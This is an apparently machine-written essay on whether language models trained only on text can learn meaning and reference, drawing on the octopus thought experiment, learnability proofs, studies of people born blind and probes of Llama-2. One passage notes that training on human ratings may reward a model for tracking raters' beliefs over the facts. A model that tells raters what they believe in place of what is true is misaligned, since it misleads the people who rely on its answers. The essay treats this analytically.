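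In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer depends on mapping words to real things.

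They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. But Julian Michael (2020) recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* that when the blogger Gwern Branwen gave some of the same prompts to the newer GPT-3, it got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that later models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults.

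Michael doesn't think this refutes the argument. Bender and Koller offered the octopus to show what its input lacks, and they predicted only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose it, which no list of passed tests can rule out. They also admit that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as systems trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a critic can treat any success this way, performance can't settle the matter, and the argument depends on its premises.

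### Meaning as a role among concepts

The most fundamental objection is to the premise that meaning connects form to something outside language. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out, does not determine meaning. Some meaningful phrases refer to nothing. Nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, and San Francisco has no king, but we can still reason that a king of San Francisco would live in a nice part of town. Other expressions share a referent but differ in meaning. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, and people used both for a long time without knowing that.

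Their most persuasive example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, make them larger than a house, or track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You can recognise all of these as stamps, though you have never considered most of them, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

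If this is right, text is a promising source of meaning, because people's concepts shaped it. Piantadosi and Hill compare a language model to an astronomer who works out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a result that an observer who records only one dimension of a dynamical system over time can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Text might likewise be a narrow record of thought from which a learner could recover some of thought's structure. They do not claim that a learner could recover all of that structure. On their account, the octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, much as people before modern chemistry did not know that water is H₂O, but "water" still meant something to those people.

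Some of these examples, such as the aphid-sized accordion, don't count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by communicative intents and explicitly allow intents about hypothetical worlds. The stamp is a stronger objection, since it shows that a list of referents would leave out most of what people know when they know the word. But it doesn't show that a word's role is enough to give it meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and falls as rain. Its inhabitants' word "water" could have exactly the same role as ours and still refer to something else. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words, and treat it as one optional part of a word's role.

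Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are more skeptical, think that relations among representations fix the meaning of logical words such as "and", which connect statements, but leave nearly every other word defined only by other words. This dispute matters less for concept convergence than it might seem, because convergence is about how learners group and relate things. That is close to what Piantadosi and Hill mean by conceptual role, whether or not it counts as meaning.

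### What a learner can get from assertions

A great deal of text indirectly records facts about meaning, which complicates the premise that training data contain only form. For example, programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that assert what a program should output, and these assertions are usually true. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could get some of the meaning of a programming language from such tests, but they count this as partial grounding because they think a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise the tests.

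In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much such assertions could teach an ideal learner. The learner can name any two expressions and a context, and an oracle truthfully answers whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner succeeds if it can give every expression a label so that the labels can be used to tell which expressions are equal in any given context.

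Suppose first that each expression has the same value wherever it is allowed to occur, a property they call strong transparency. The learner then has a simple method. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order and, for each expression, asks about one string after another until it finds an equal. The position of that string becomes the expression's label. The search always ends, because at worst the expression matches itself. Here is an invented language, with two interpretations that the learner never sees:

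| Expression | First equal string | Value if \* means addition | Value if \* means multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zo | zo | 1 | 2 |
| mu | mu | 2 | 4 |
| ta | ta | 3 | 8 |
| zo\*zo | mu | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| zo\*mu | ta | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| mu\*zo | ta | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The learner correctly puts "zo\*mu" and "mu\*zo" in the same group as "ta", although it has never seen a number. Merrill and colleagues' first theorem guarantees this for every strongly transparent language. But the learner can't tell whether "zo" means one or two. More assertions won't help, because adding whole numbers and multiplying the matching powers of two have the same structure. So a learner can sort expressions by meaning without knowing what they refer to.

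Sorting can itself fail when values change with context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number *M*, which may be infinite. Each program specifies a number *n*, and the learner has to know when the expression "*n* is less than *M*" equals "true". Suppose it asks about *n* = 5, 80 and 1,000 and gets "yes" each time. *M* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. After any finite number of "yes" answers, *M* could still be infinite or just above the largest number tested, and the answers for larger values of *n* would differ between the two cases. So no learner that eventually stops asking can be right about every language in the family.

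This result is weaker evidence against text-only learning than it first appears. The learner fails because it must answer perfectly in infinitely many cases. Variation with context doesn't cause the failure by itself, since a learner that already knew *M* would have no trouble. A sighted person who could try only finitely many values of *n* would fail too. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find the answer by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

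### From toy languages to real text

In some ways, a language model has a harder job than the toy learner, because it can't query an oracle during training and has to learn from whatever people wrote. Merrill and colleagues hope that a general preference for truth partly makes up for this. For example, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" works like an assertion that two descriptions have the same value. But writers also say false things and leave out obvious ones. Michael illustrates this by asking whether "pigs fly" or "pigs walk" is the more common phrase. He also describes a test in which the language model BERT had to complete "A robin is not a", and its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". Predicting what people write is different from predicting what is true, so a model might have learned a fact that its predictions don't show.

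Natural language is also far from strongly transparent. What "she", "here" and "the dog" refer to changes constantly and can depend on facts that no text mentions. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make the task harder, but they don't prove anything about natural language.

However, a model's understanding doesn't need to be perfect, since people misunderstand pronouns too. The formal definition allows no errors, and the paper that proposes it leaves an approximate version to future work. Real text also contains much more than statements of equality. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that stories tend to recount events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and that sentences tend to mention closely related things near each other. They also cite a later paper by Merrill and others, from 2024, as evidence that language models can use co-occurrence statistics to learn when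 one sentence entails another.

Bender and Koller's premise that models train only on form doesn't fit today's chatbots well. In later stages of training, people rate the chatbots' answers, and a rating for accuracy is information about how an answer relates to the world. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also train on data with explicit information about meaning, so their argument, taken strictly, covers only the first stage of training.

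### Rotating the colour circle

The remaining premise is that form doesn't carry enough signal to recover what words are about. Bender and Koller support it with a second thought experiment. A model trains on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that the test is unfair, and say they made it so deliberately, because the training data never connect the word "dog" to any picture.

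The computer scientist Anders Søgaard disagreed in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), arguing that raw text is probably enough to learn what words refer to. People everywhere write about roughly the same world, so the patterns in which concepts occur together should be similar across languages and kinds of data. If words in text have nearly the same arrangement as things in photographs, and only one way of matching the two arrangements fits well, a learner could find that match without being shown which word goes with which thing. Translation provides a precedent in a 2017 system, cited by Piantadosi and Hill, that aligned the word representations of two languages without a dictionary, well enough to translate between them.

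Søgaard's argument requires that there be only one good fit, but a symmetrical arrangement can have several. For example, six colours could be spaced equally around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. If every colour word moved one place round, so that "red" named yellow and "yellow" named green, the distances between the words would stay exactly the same. Representational similarity analysis would give the rotated system a perfect score. A learner that knew only these distances could not tell which assignment was right.

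Real colours are less symmetrical than the circle. For example, yellow at full strength is much lighter than blue, and people write about bright yellows and deep blues. The table gives the lightness of the six pure colours on a standard computer screen, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and the lightness of the colour each word would name after two kinds of rearrangement.

| Word | Actual lightness | After moving one place round | After swapping red with blue and yellow with cyan |
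| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 53 | 97 | 32 |
| yellow | 97 | 88 | 91 |
| green | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| cyan | 91 | 32 | 97 |
| blue | 32 | 60 | 53 |
| magenta | 60 | 53 | 60 |

Lightness rules out the rotation, because the rotated lightness values have a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual ones. The swap is a mirror image of the circle, so it also preserves every distance, but it is harder to detect because its lightness values have a correlation of 0.86 with the actual ones. A learner with slightly noisy information could easily accept it. To rule it out, the learner would need further asymmetries, such as the association of red with fire and blood and of blue with sea and sky. Those are words too, so the learner would have to match colours, objects and temperatures to the world all at once, but each added relation would leave fewer rearrangements that fit.

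No number of asymmetries can answer a more general version of the objection. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure, if you are free to choose what counts as a relation among them. For example, random objects can stand in for the colours if "lighter than" can mean any list of pairs. Structure therefore picks out the world only if some relations are more eligible than others to be what words mean. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis already believe something close to this, so they have an answer to Newman that sceptics lack.

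Even a unique fit wouldn't fully show that the octopus can learn what words mean from text alone. Harnad had argued that codebreakers can decipher unknown scripts because they already know a language and the world. Søgaard's learner similarly needs two structures to map onto each other, and the octopus has only one. Søgaard's argument, if it works, shows that text contains enough information to determine what its words refer to, but a learner with only text may be unable to use that information to identify a coconut.

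### How a model's states could be about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes any internal state, in a brain or a machine, be about something. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. A representation of dogs might connect to actual dogs (referential grounding), to stored sights and sounds (sensorimotor), to other words such as "pet" (relational), to a conversation partner's use of the word (communicative), or to a database of facts (epistemic). They argue that only a connection to actual dogs solves the problem, because the others link one representation to another. Their objection also applies to Harnad's own solution, since tying "horse" to a stored image doesn't explain why the image is about horses.

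Drawing on philosophical theories of mental representation, they set two main conditions for an internal state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about that thing through some causal chain, and the system must use the information. Second, the state must have the *function* of carrying that information, which it acquires when evolution or learning preserves the state because it carries the information. The second condition allows for mistakes. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex fire in response to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. When one of them fires in response to an illusory edge, it misrepresents what is there.

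A text-only model can meet the causal condition through the people who wrote its training data, just as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are causally connected to uranium through other people. The functional condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in training is to predict tokens, and success is measured by how well those predictions match the text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that training can still give a model's internal states a function that involves the world. The first concerns the later stage of training. If raters prefer the more accurate of two answers, training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely, so it keeps internal states that help the model track the facts. A model can meet this condition and still make things up, just as a neuron that detects edges can respond to an illusory one. The second argument, which they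 call more controversial, applies to training on prediction alone. Like the learner who mapped the valley to predict walking times, a model can often save capacity by tracking the situation behind many different descriptions. They think this happens in limited domains, and their main example is a small network trained on transcripts of Othello games.

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher, objected that a fairly marginal stage of training can't determine whether a model's words mean anything, because models are already impressive without it. Defenders of the view he criticized reply that how capable a system is and whether its states are about the world are separate questions. Many simple organisms have states that are about the world, and a very capable system could have none.

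That seems right, but their argument from ratings has another weakness, because raters reward what they *believe* to be accurate. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would earn the same reward as one that tracked the facts when the raters are right, and more when they are wrong. So it is unclear whether training gives the state the function of tracking the facts or the raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss general worries of this kind as misguided, arguing that theories of representation are meant to explain behaviour. But here the two functions predict different behaviour. The problem is smaller when the reward comes from running a program or checking a proof, because raters' mistaken beliefs then have less influence.

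Their account implies that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They doubt that the internal states of CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions, refer to anything, because the matching task doesn't clearly give those states the function of tracking the world. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the account. But it does explain why adding a second kind of data, which is also just numbers by the time it reaches the network, would not automatically provide grounding.

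### Borrowed grounding

Harnad returned to the subject in a 2024 paper on ChatGPT, *Language Writ Large*. He was surprised by how much ChatGPT could do without a direct sensorimotor connection between words and things, and said that nobody yet knew why. He suggested, among other things, that definitions and descriptions draw on grounding their writers already have, and that at a large enough scale the shape of language begins to resemble the shape of what it describes. He thus conceded a good deal to Piantadosi and Hill about structure, but he still denied that such a system understands anything, because it lacks that sensorimotor connection.

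Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalize the idea of borrowing in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. In their account, a person can get from a question to a set of claims about the world either by consulting written content and interpreting it or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. People are also connected to the world directly, through experience, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

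This is hard to dispute as a description of where the training data come from, but it assumes much of its conclusion if used to argue that models' states mean nothing by themselves. In their diagram, the user's interpretation turns a model's output into claims about the world, so the formalism rules out from the start that the model's own states could be about anything. It also counts an output as sound only if an idealised person could draw it from reliable human content.

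These authors disagree about whether borrowed reference counts as real reference. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), think that it may. Their reasoning, as summarised in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that we can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because we belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. A model trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. The obvious objection is that a parrot also gets its words from a community. Answering it requires explaining what a member of the community does that a parrot doesn't, and the conditions set by Coelho Mollo and Millière are one attempt.

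### Reference and organisation are separate questions

*Agentic Large Language Models* also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The question covers at least two others, whether the model's words refer to things in the world and whether its concepts are organised like ours.

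A system's words could refer to the same things as ours even if its concepts were organised differently. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. If a model inherits reference from its community in the same way, its words could refer to dogs and wolves even if it represented dogs as more like cars than like wolves, which would make its concepts a poor match for human ones.

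Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "swamp" language model whose randomly set weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. On their account, the swamp model's internal states have no functions because it has no history of learning, so those states refer to nothing. But because the weights are identical, no experiment on behaviour or internal states could tell the two models apart, and both would get the same score on every comparison with human concepts.

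Concept convergence is about how concepts are organised, so someone who agrees with Bender and Koller about reference can still expect a text-only model to group and relate things much as people do. People born blind use colour words without ever having seen a colour, but this does not mean that their colour concepts must be disorganised. Reference matters when a system acts. A model that controls a vehicle may have arranged "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "lamp post" exactly as a person would, but it will protect pedestrians only if something connects its concept of a pedestrian to the people in front of it.

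## What people born blind learn from language

People blind from birth are the closest human case to a learner that has to get visual facts from words. The philosopher John Locke thought that such a person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still suppose that "yellow" described how marigolds feel. Bedny and colleagues (2019) recount that educational psychologists of the 1930s called blind people's talk of colour and light "verbalisms", because they thought the words had no meaning for the speakers. Experiments since the 1970s have mostly contradicted Locke, although they have also found gaps in blind people's knowledge that sight would have filled.

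### Verbs of seeing and colour words

Bedny and colleagues compared how blind and sighted adults judge similarities in meaning among verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle". Both groups distinguished ways of looking by length and intensity, so that staring is prolonged and intense while peeking is brief. They also distinguished kinds of light by brightness and steadiness, so that a flash is bright and comes in bursts while a glow is faint and steady. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe the two groups' judgements as virtually indistinguishable.

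Locke's marigold example fails even for young children. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical things and that only eyes can detect them. Blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to blue, and many link red with heat and blue with cold. A sighted person could have learned to link red with heat from glowing embers. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) ask how people who have never seen an ember could have such similar associations. Language is the obvious candidate, though sight seems to strengthen some associations. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that early blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

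People can know an object's colour but make little use of it when judging which other objects are similar. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, cite an earlier experiment in which blind and sighted people judged how similar everyday objects are. The two groups' judgements were highly correlated (above 0.88), but blind participants gave colour less weight, even if they could say that bananas are yellow. A quiz on the colours of fruit would not detect this difference in people or in language models.

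### What blind people know about animals

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, with another 35 sighted people for reference. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The experimenters calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated these frequencies between groups, much as in RSA. They also scored each property from 0 to 1 on how easily it can be put into words, based on how consistently sighted people labelled their piles.

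| Property | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people did worst on colour and agreed most with sighted people about shape. If they mainly remembered what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people described in a word or two. The labels for shape were long and vague ("four legs" fits many animals).

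Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but can't work out that a polar bear is white from the fact that it is a mammal.

The mistakes fit this explanation. About half of the blind participants said that hippos and rhinos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all sighted participants said skin. When the experimenters asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, and 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. In one case, inference led most blind participants to the correct answer, that sharks have scales, as fish do. Most sighted participants said skin; the scales are too fine to see easily.

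Blind people's knowledge was also coarser than sighted people's. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

Some of the gap may come from blind participants knowing less about animals in general, as well as from lack of sight. They rated the animals as less familiar. Diet is hardly a visual property, yet they also agreed less with the sighted group about what the animals eat (an average correlation of 0.36, against 0.57 among sighted people).

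Sighted people also differ among themselves in how they compare animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) found that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar birds are than about how similar places such as swamps and bays are. They point out that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance when comparing animals, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. So even if a text-only model's judgements about crows and doves differ from those of the average sighted city-dweller, its concepts of birds could still be within the human range.

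### Knowing an object's colour and knowing why it has it

Whether colour is the property that language conveys worst, as it appears to be, depends on which kind of colour knowledge is tested. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested both knowledge of facts, such as that bananas are yellow, and understanding of why things have the colours they do. Marina Bedny, the paper's senior author, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that people since Locke have assumed blind people would lack the second kind.

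Blind and sighted participants differed greatly on simple facts about color. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one study, all of the sighted participants but only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

Blind and sighted participants agreed much more when the question was about why objects have the colours they do. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought that two lemons probably would but two cars probably would not. They also thought that two stop signs probably would, because a stop sign's colour is part of how it works. A control question asked how likely two people were to use an object for the same purpose. Cars got high ratings and natural things such as leaves got low ones, so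 participants weren't simply rating natural things highly on every question.

The most telling part used invented objects. Participants could not have seen these objects or heard what colour they were, so they had to reason from the kind of thing each object was. Blind and sighted people's ratings followed the same pattern, and the two groups did not reliably differ in how they treated natural things and artifacts, though they had differed slightly with real objects.

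Hauptman and colleagues extended this to the number of colours an object has. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people about 60 manufactured objects, arranged in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but not the other, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups estimated more colours for the objects that benefit from them. Separate ratings of how useful the colours would be correlated with the blind group's estimates (0.82) about as strongly as with the sighted group's (0.84). One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant said only that the ones at home were colourful.

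The experimenters put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of individual people in either group. On the differences within pairs, a finer test, it resembled the blind group (0.60) more than the sighted group (0.23), but with only 30 pairs the gap could easily be chance. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, so a version that takes only text may still have been trained on pictures. When asked about the manual, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", which suggests that at least some of its explanations are borrowed from sighted writers.

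### Word associations or inference

In a reply to the animal study, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan proposed that a learner could get visual knowledge from text by tracking which words occur together, without a theory of why things look as they do. They used word vectors, lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which each word appears, and found that these predicted both blind and sighted people's judgements of animals. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) reported in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* that the vectors predicted colour less well than shape, and predicted colour only for the blind group.

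The dispute is partly about what makes a property easy to learn from language. Kim and colleagues measured how readily people name colours when asked, which differs from how often colours come up in ordinary talk. They acknowledged that people might seldom mention animals' colours, though they knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) then analysed text corpora and argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This is reporting bias again, because people rarely write that crows are black. If Ostarek and colleagues are right, the poor result for colour doesn't count against learning from word statistics, because the statistics contain little about it.

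The good result for shape doesn't prove that blind people infer what animals look like, either. A learner could instead copy features from neighbouring words, and the two accounts make nearly the same predictions about familiar animals. Word vectors place "robin" near other birds and "hippo" near other mammals, so a learner that only copied would conclude that robins have feathers and, wrongly, that hippos have fur.

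Anceresi and colleagues looked for a more direct sign that blind people rely on word statistics. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 early blind and 21 sighted Italians heard real and made-up adjectives and decided as fast as they could which were real. People usually recognise a word faster if its nearest neighbours in meaning, as measured by word vectors, are very close to it. The effect was about one and a half times as strong in the blind group. This fits the idea that blind people lean more on language, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The experiment also measured how fast people recognise words, not what they know about colours.

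The invented objects are better evidence for inference. Hauptman and colleagues report a finding by Liu and colleagues that smaller language models sometimes give the wrong colour for an object, such as "green" for a banana, because writers mention that colour more often. Blind people don't seem to make this mistake, which also suggests that they use inference. They probably rely on both inference and what they're told, since nobody could deduce that American school buses are yellow.

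The two accounts have different implications for a text-only model. If blind people succeed through word associations, the model can learn from the same source and has far more of it, so their success should carry over fairly directly. The model may even do better on arbitrary facts. For example, GPT-4 gives pink as the color of axolotls and brown as the color of aardvarks, which few people, blind or sighted, have been told often enough to remember.

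If people born blind succeed by inference, a model has to learn how explanations work as well as what they contain. Text is full of reasons for colours, such as ripeness, camouflage and the need to stop traffic. But blind people may interpret those explanations using habits of inference that are not in the text. Sighted and blind people seem to share these habits, and young children already use an animal's kind to guess what is inside it. A model would have to learn the habits from writing. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether language models form causal theories of appearance or use their large memories to imitate people who have them. The difference matters for concept convergence, because a model that only imitates could match people's judgements about every familiar object and then differ on a new one.

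### Traces of touch and sight

Two studies from 2025 show that blind people's nonvisual experience affects their concepts. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate 100 nouns, from 0 to 5, for how strongly people experience each thing through each of six senses. The average vision ratings, 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, did not differ reliably. The experimenters asked about "people" in general because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate vision zero every time, so the similar ratings show that blind people know how others experience things such as peacocks.

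Blind people gave touch an average rating of 3.35 and sighted people 2.74, although both groups were asked about people in general. The difference appeared for food, instruments, fabrics and things with a strong smell, but not for animals, perhaps because few people in either group have handled animals such as storks or alligators.

Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, tested 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers, who had six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone. Blind people produced as many gestures as sighted people for objects they could handle, such as a spoon, but fewer for animals and for large things such as bridges. They were also less likely to trace an outline in the air or to act out an animal with their own bodies. Blind people's limited chance to observe gestures is a weaker explanation for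 these differences, because they gestured as much as sighted people for objects they could handle. When the same participants listed features in words, the two groups' answers were broadly similar and differed only in finer details, mostly about animals. Tests that use only words may therefore overstate how alike two people's concepts are, and nearly all tests of language models use only words.

### Why a blind person is not a text-only learner

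Blind people can use touch to learn many properties that sighted people usually learn by looking, such as size and shape. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls these properties remappable. For example, a blind person can learn what four legs and a tail are like by stroking a cat and handling a toy horse. The strong agreement between blind and sighted people about animal shape is therefore weaker evidence of what can be learned from text than their agreement about colour, which people can't perceive by touch or hearing.

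The brains of people born blind also differ from language models in relevant ways. Their occipital lobe, which normally handles vision, responds to language. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this gives them extra capacity for understanding complicated sentences. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues found that blind people's brains have regions specialised for living things, despite the differences in how they judge birds. If evolution prepared the brain to treat living things as a separate domain, a blind child starts with a division that a language model has to learn.

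Blind children also learn words while moving about, handling things and talking with people who can answer their questions. Even so, blindness affects which words they say early on. Campbell and colleagues compared 36 blind children, who were 32 months old on average, with 72 sighted children who had vocabularies of the same size but were 24 months old on average. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see".

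Deafness is a parallel case with the same limitation. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment in which deaf signers could describe 95% of the sounds, partly because they felt them as vibrations. Blind and deaf people show that a mind can do without one sense when it has the others, but no group of people lacks all of them.

Blind people's failure to learn a fact from language also doesn't mean that a model will fail to learn it. Half of blind people may not know that polar bears are white, but a model trained on trillions of words can pick up a fact that a person would hear only a few times.

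### Language as part of the human environment

Other people have most of their senses intact but little or no language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026, *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*) argue from such cases that language helps to form human concepts as well as to express them. Deaf children without access to a conventional sign language have trouble reasoning about space and about what other people think. Adults who lose language after a stroke find it hard to focus on a single property, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. In laboratory experiments, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020, *Finding categories through words*) found that people learn a new category more easily when its features are easy to name.

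Each of these findings has a weakness. A deaf child without sign language misses much of ordinary social life, and a stroke can damage more than language. The laboratory result avoids both problems, but it is about how easily people learn a category, and they might eventually have learned it without the names.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues hold the opposite view, that language is for communication and thought does not depend on it. The brain's language network is inactive when people work with numbers or think about other minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that an ability can need language while it develops and later run without it. Evidence from the stroke patients and from deaf children supports this reply. The patients have no marked difficulty reasoning about other minds, but deaf children who never had a language to learn from do.

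Lupyan and colleagues' strongest example is exact number. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers. Very few people could invent such words on their own, but children learn them easily along with the rest of their language. Lupyan and colleagues think every vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions like this, which earlier speakers worked out and later speakers learn with little effort.

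If they are right, text is part of the environment in which people form their concepts, so a text-only model shares more of that environment than its lack of senses suggests. They predict that AI systems trained without language would struggle with distinctively human abilities such as analogy and understanding other minds. A model trained only on video could then have less humanlike concepts than one trained only on text.

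Number is a difficult case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, though. Exact number looks as natural as any abstraction, yet people surrounded by countable things may not form it without words. Wentworth could answer that the abstraction was available but they had no need of it, like the islanders who never saw snow. That answer is harder to believe for people whose neighbours count and price things every day. If people and text-only models both get the concept from number words, their agreement is poor evidence that a mind without human language would form it too.

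## Maps, dates and colours inside text-trained models

Researchers have to infer what people born blind know from ratings, sorted cards and answers to questions. With a language model, they can also examine the numbers inside it. If a text-only model arranges cities roughly as they lie on the Earth, or colours roughly as people see them, those numbers should contain something like a map or a colour circle. Several groups have found such structures, but they are hard to interpret because similar ones appear in much simpler systems that learn only from how often words occur near one another.

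### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple linear formula that reads a property, such as latitude, off a model's representations. The experimenter runs the name of a place through the model and records the numbers at one layer, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, of which there may be several thousand. The probe's estimate is

latitude ≈ *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + …

with the same weights *w* for every place. The experimenter chooses the weights that give the smallest squared errors on a training set of places whose latitudes are known, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself doesn't change.

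A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any small set of data. If the training set has 60 places and the model represents each with at least 60 numbers, some choice of weights will nearly always reproduce all 60 latitudes exactly, even if the numbers are random. Experimenters therefore test the probe on places that weren't used to fit it. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's estimates explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0.

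A good score on held-out places can still mislead if the probe is flexible enough to learn any pairing of names and numbers. To check this, experimenters shuffle the answers, so that Lima gets Oslo's latitude and Oslo gets Cairo's, and fit the probe again. The difference between the real score and the shuffled one is the probe's selectivity. They can also fit the same probe to a simpler system, such as word vectors, to see whether the result requires a language model. To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, experimenters have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether its output changes, because neither control shows this.

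### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark probed the three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights and were trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. They ran six sets of names through each model and recorded its activations at the last token of each name.

| Names | How many | Property | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
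| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

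Accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes (small neural networks) never improved R² by more than 0.02. A weighted sum is enough to recover places and dates, although the natural latents theorem doesn't guarantee that information will be this easy to extract.

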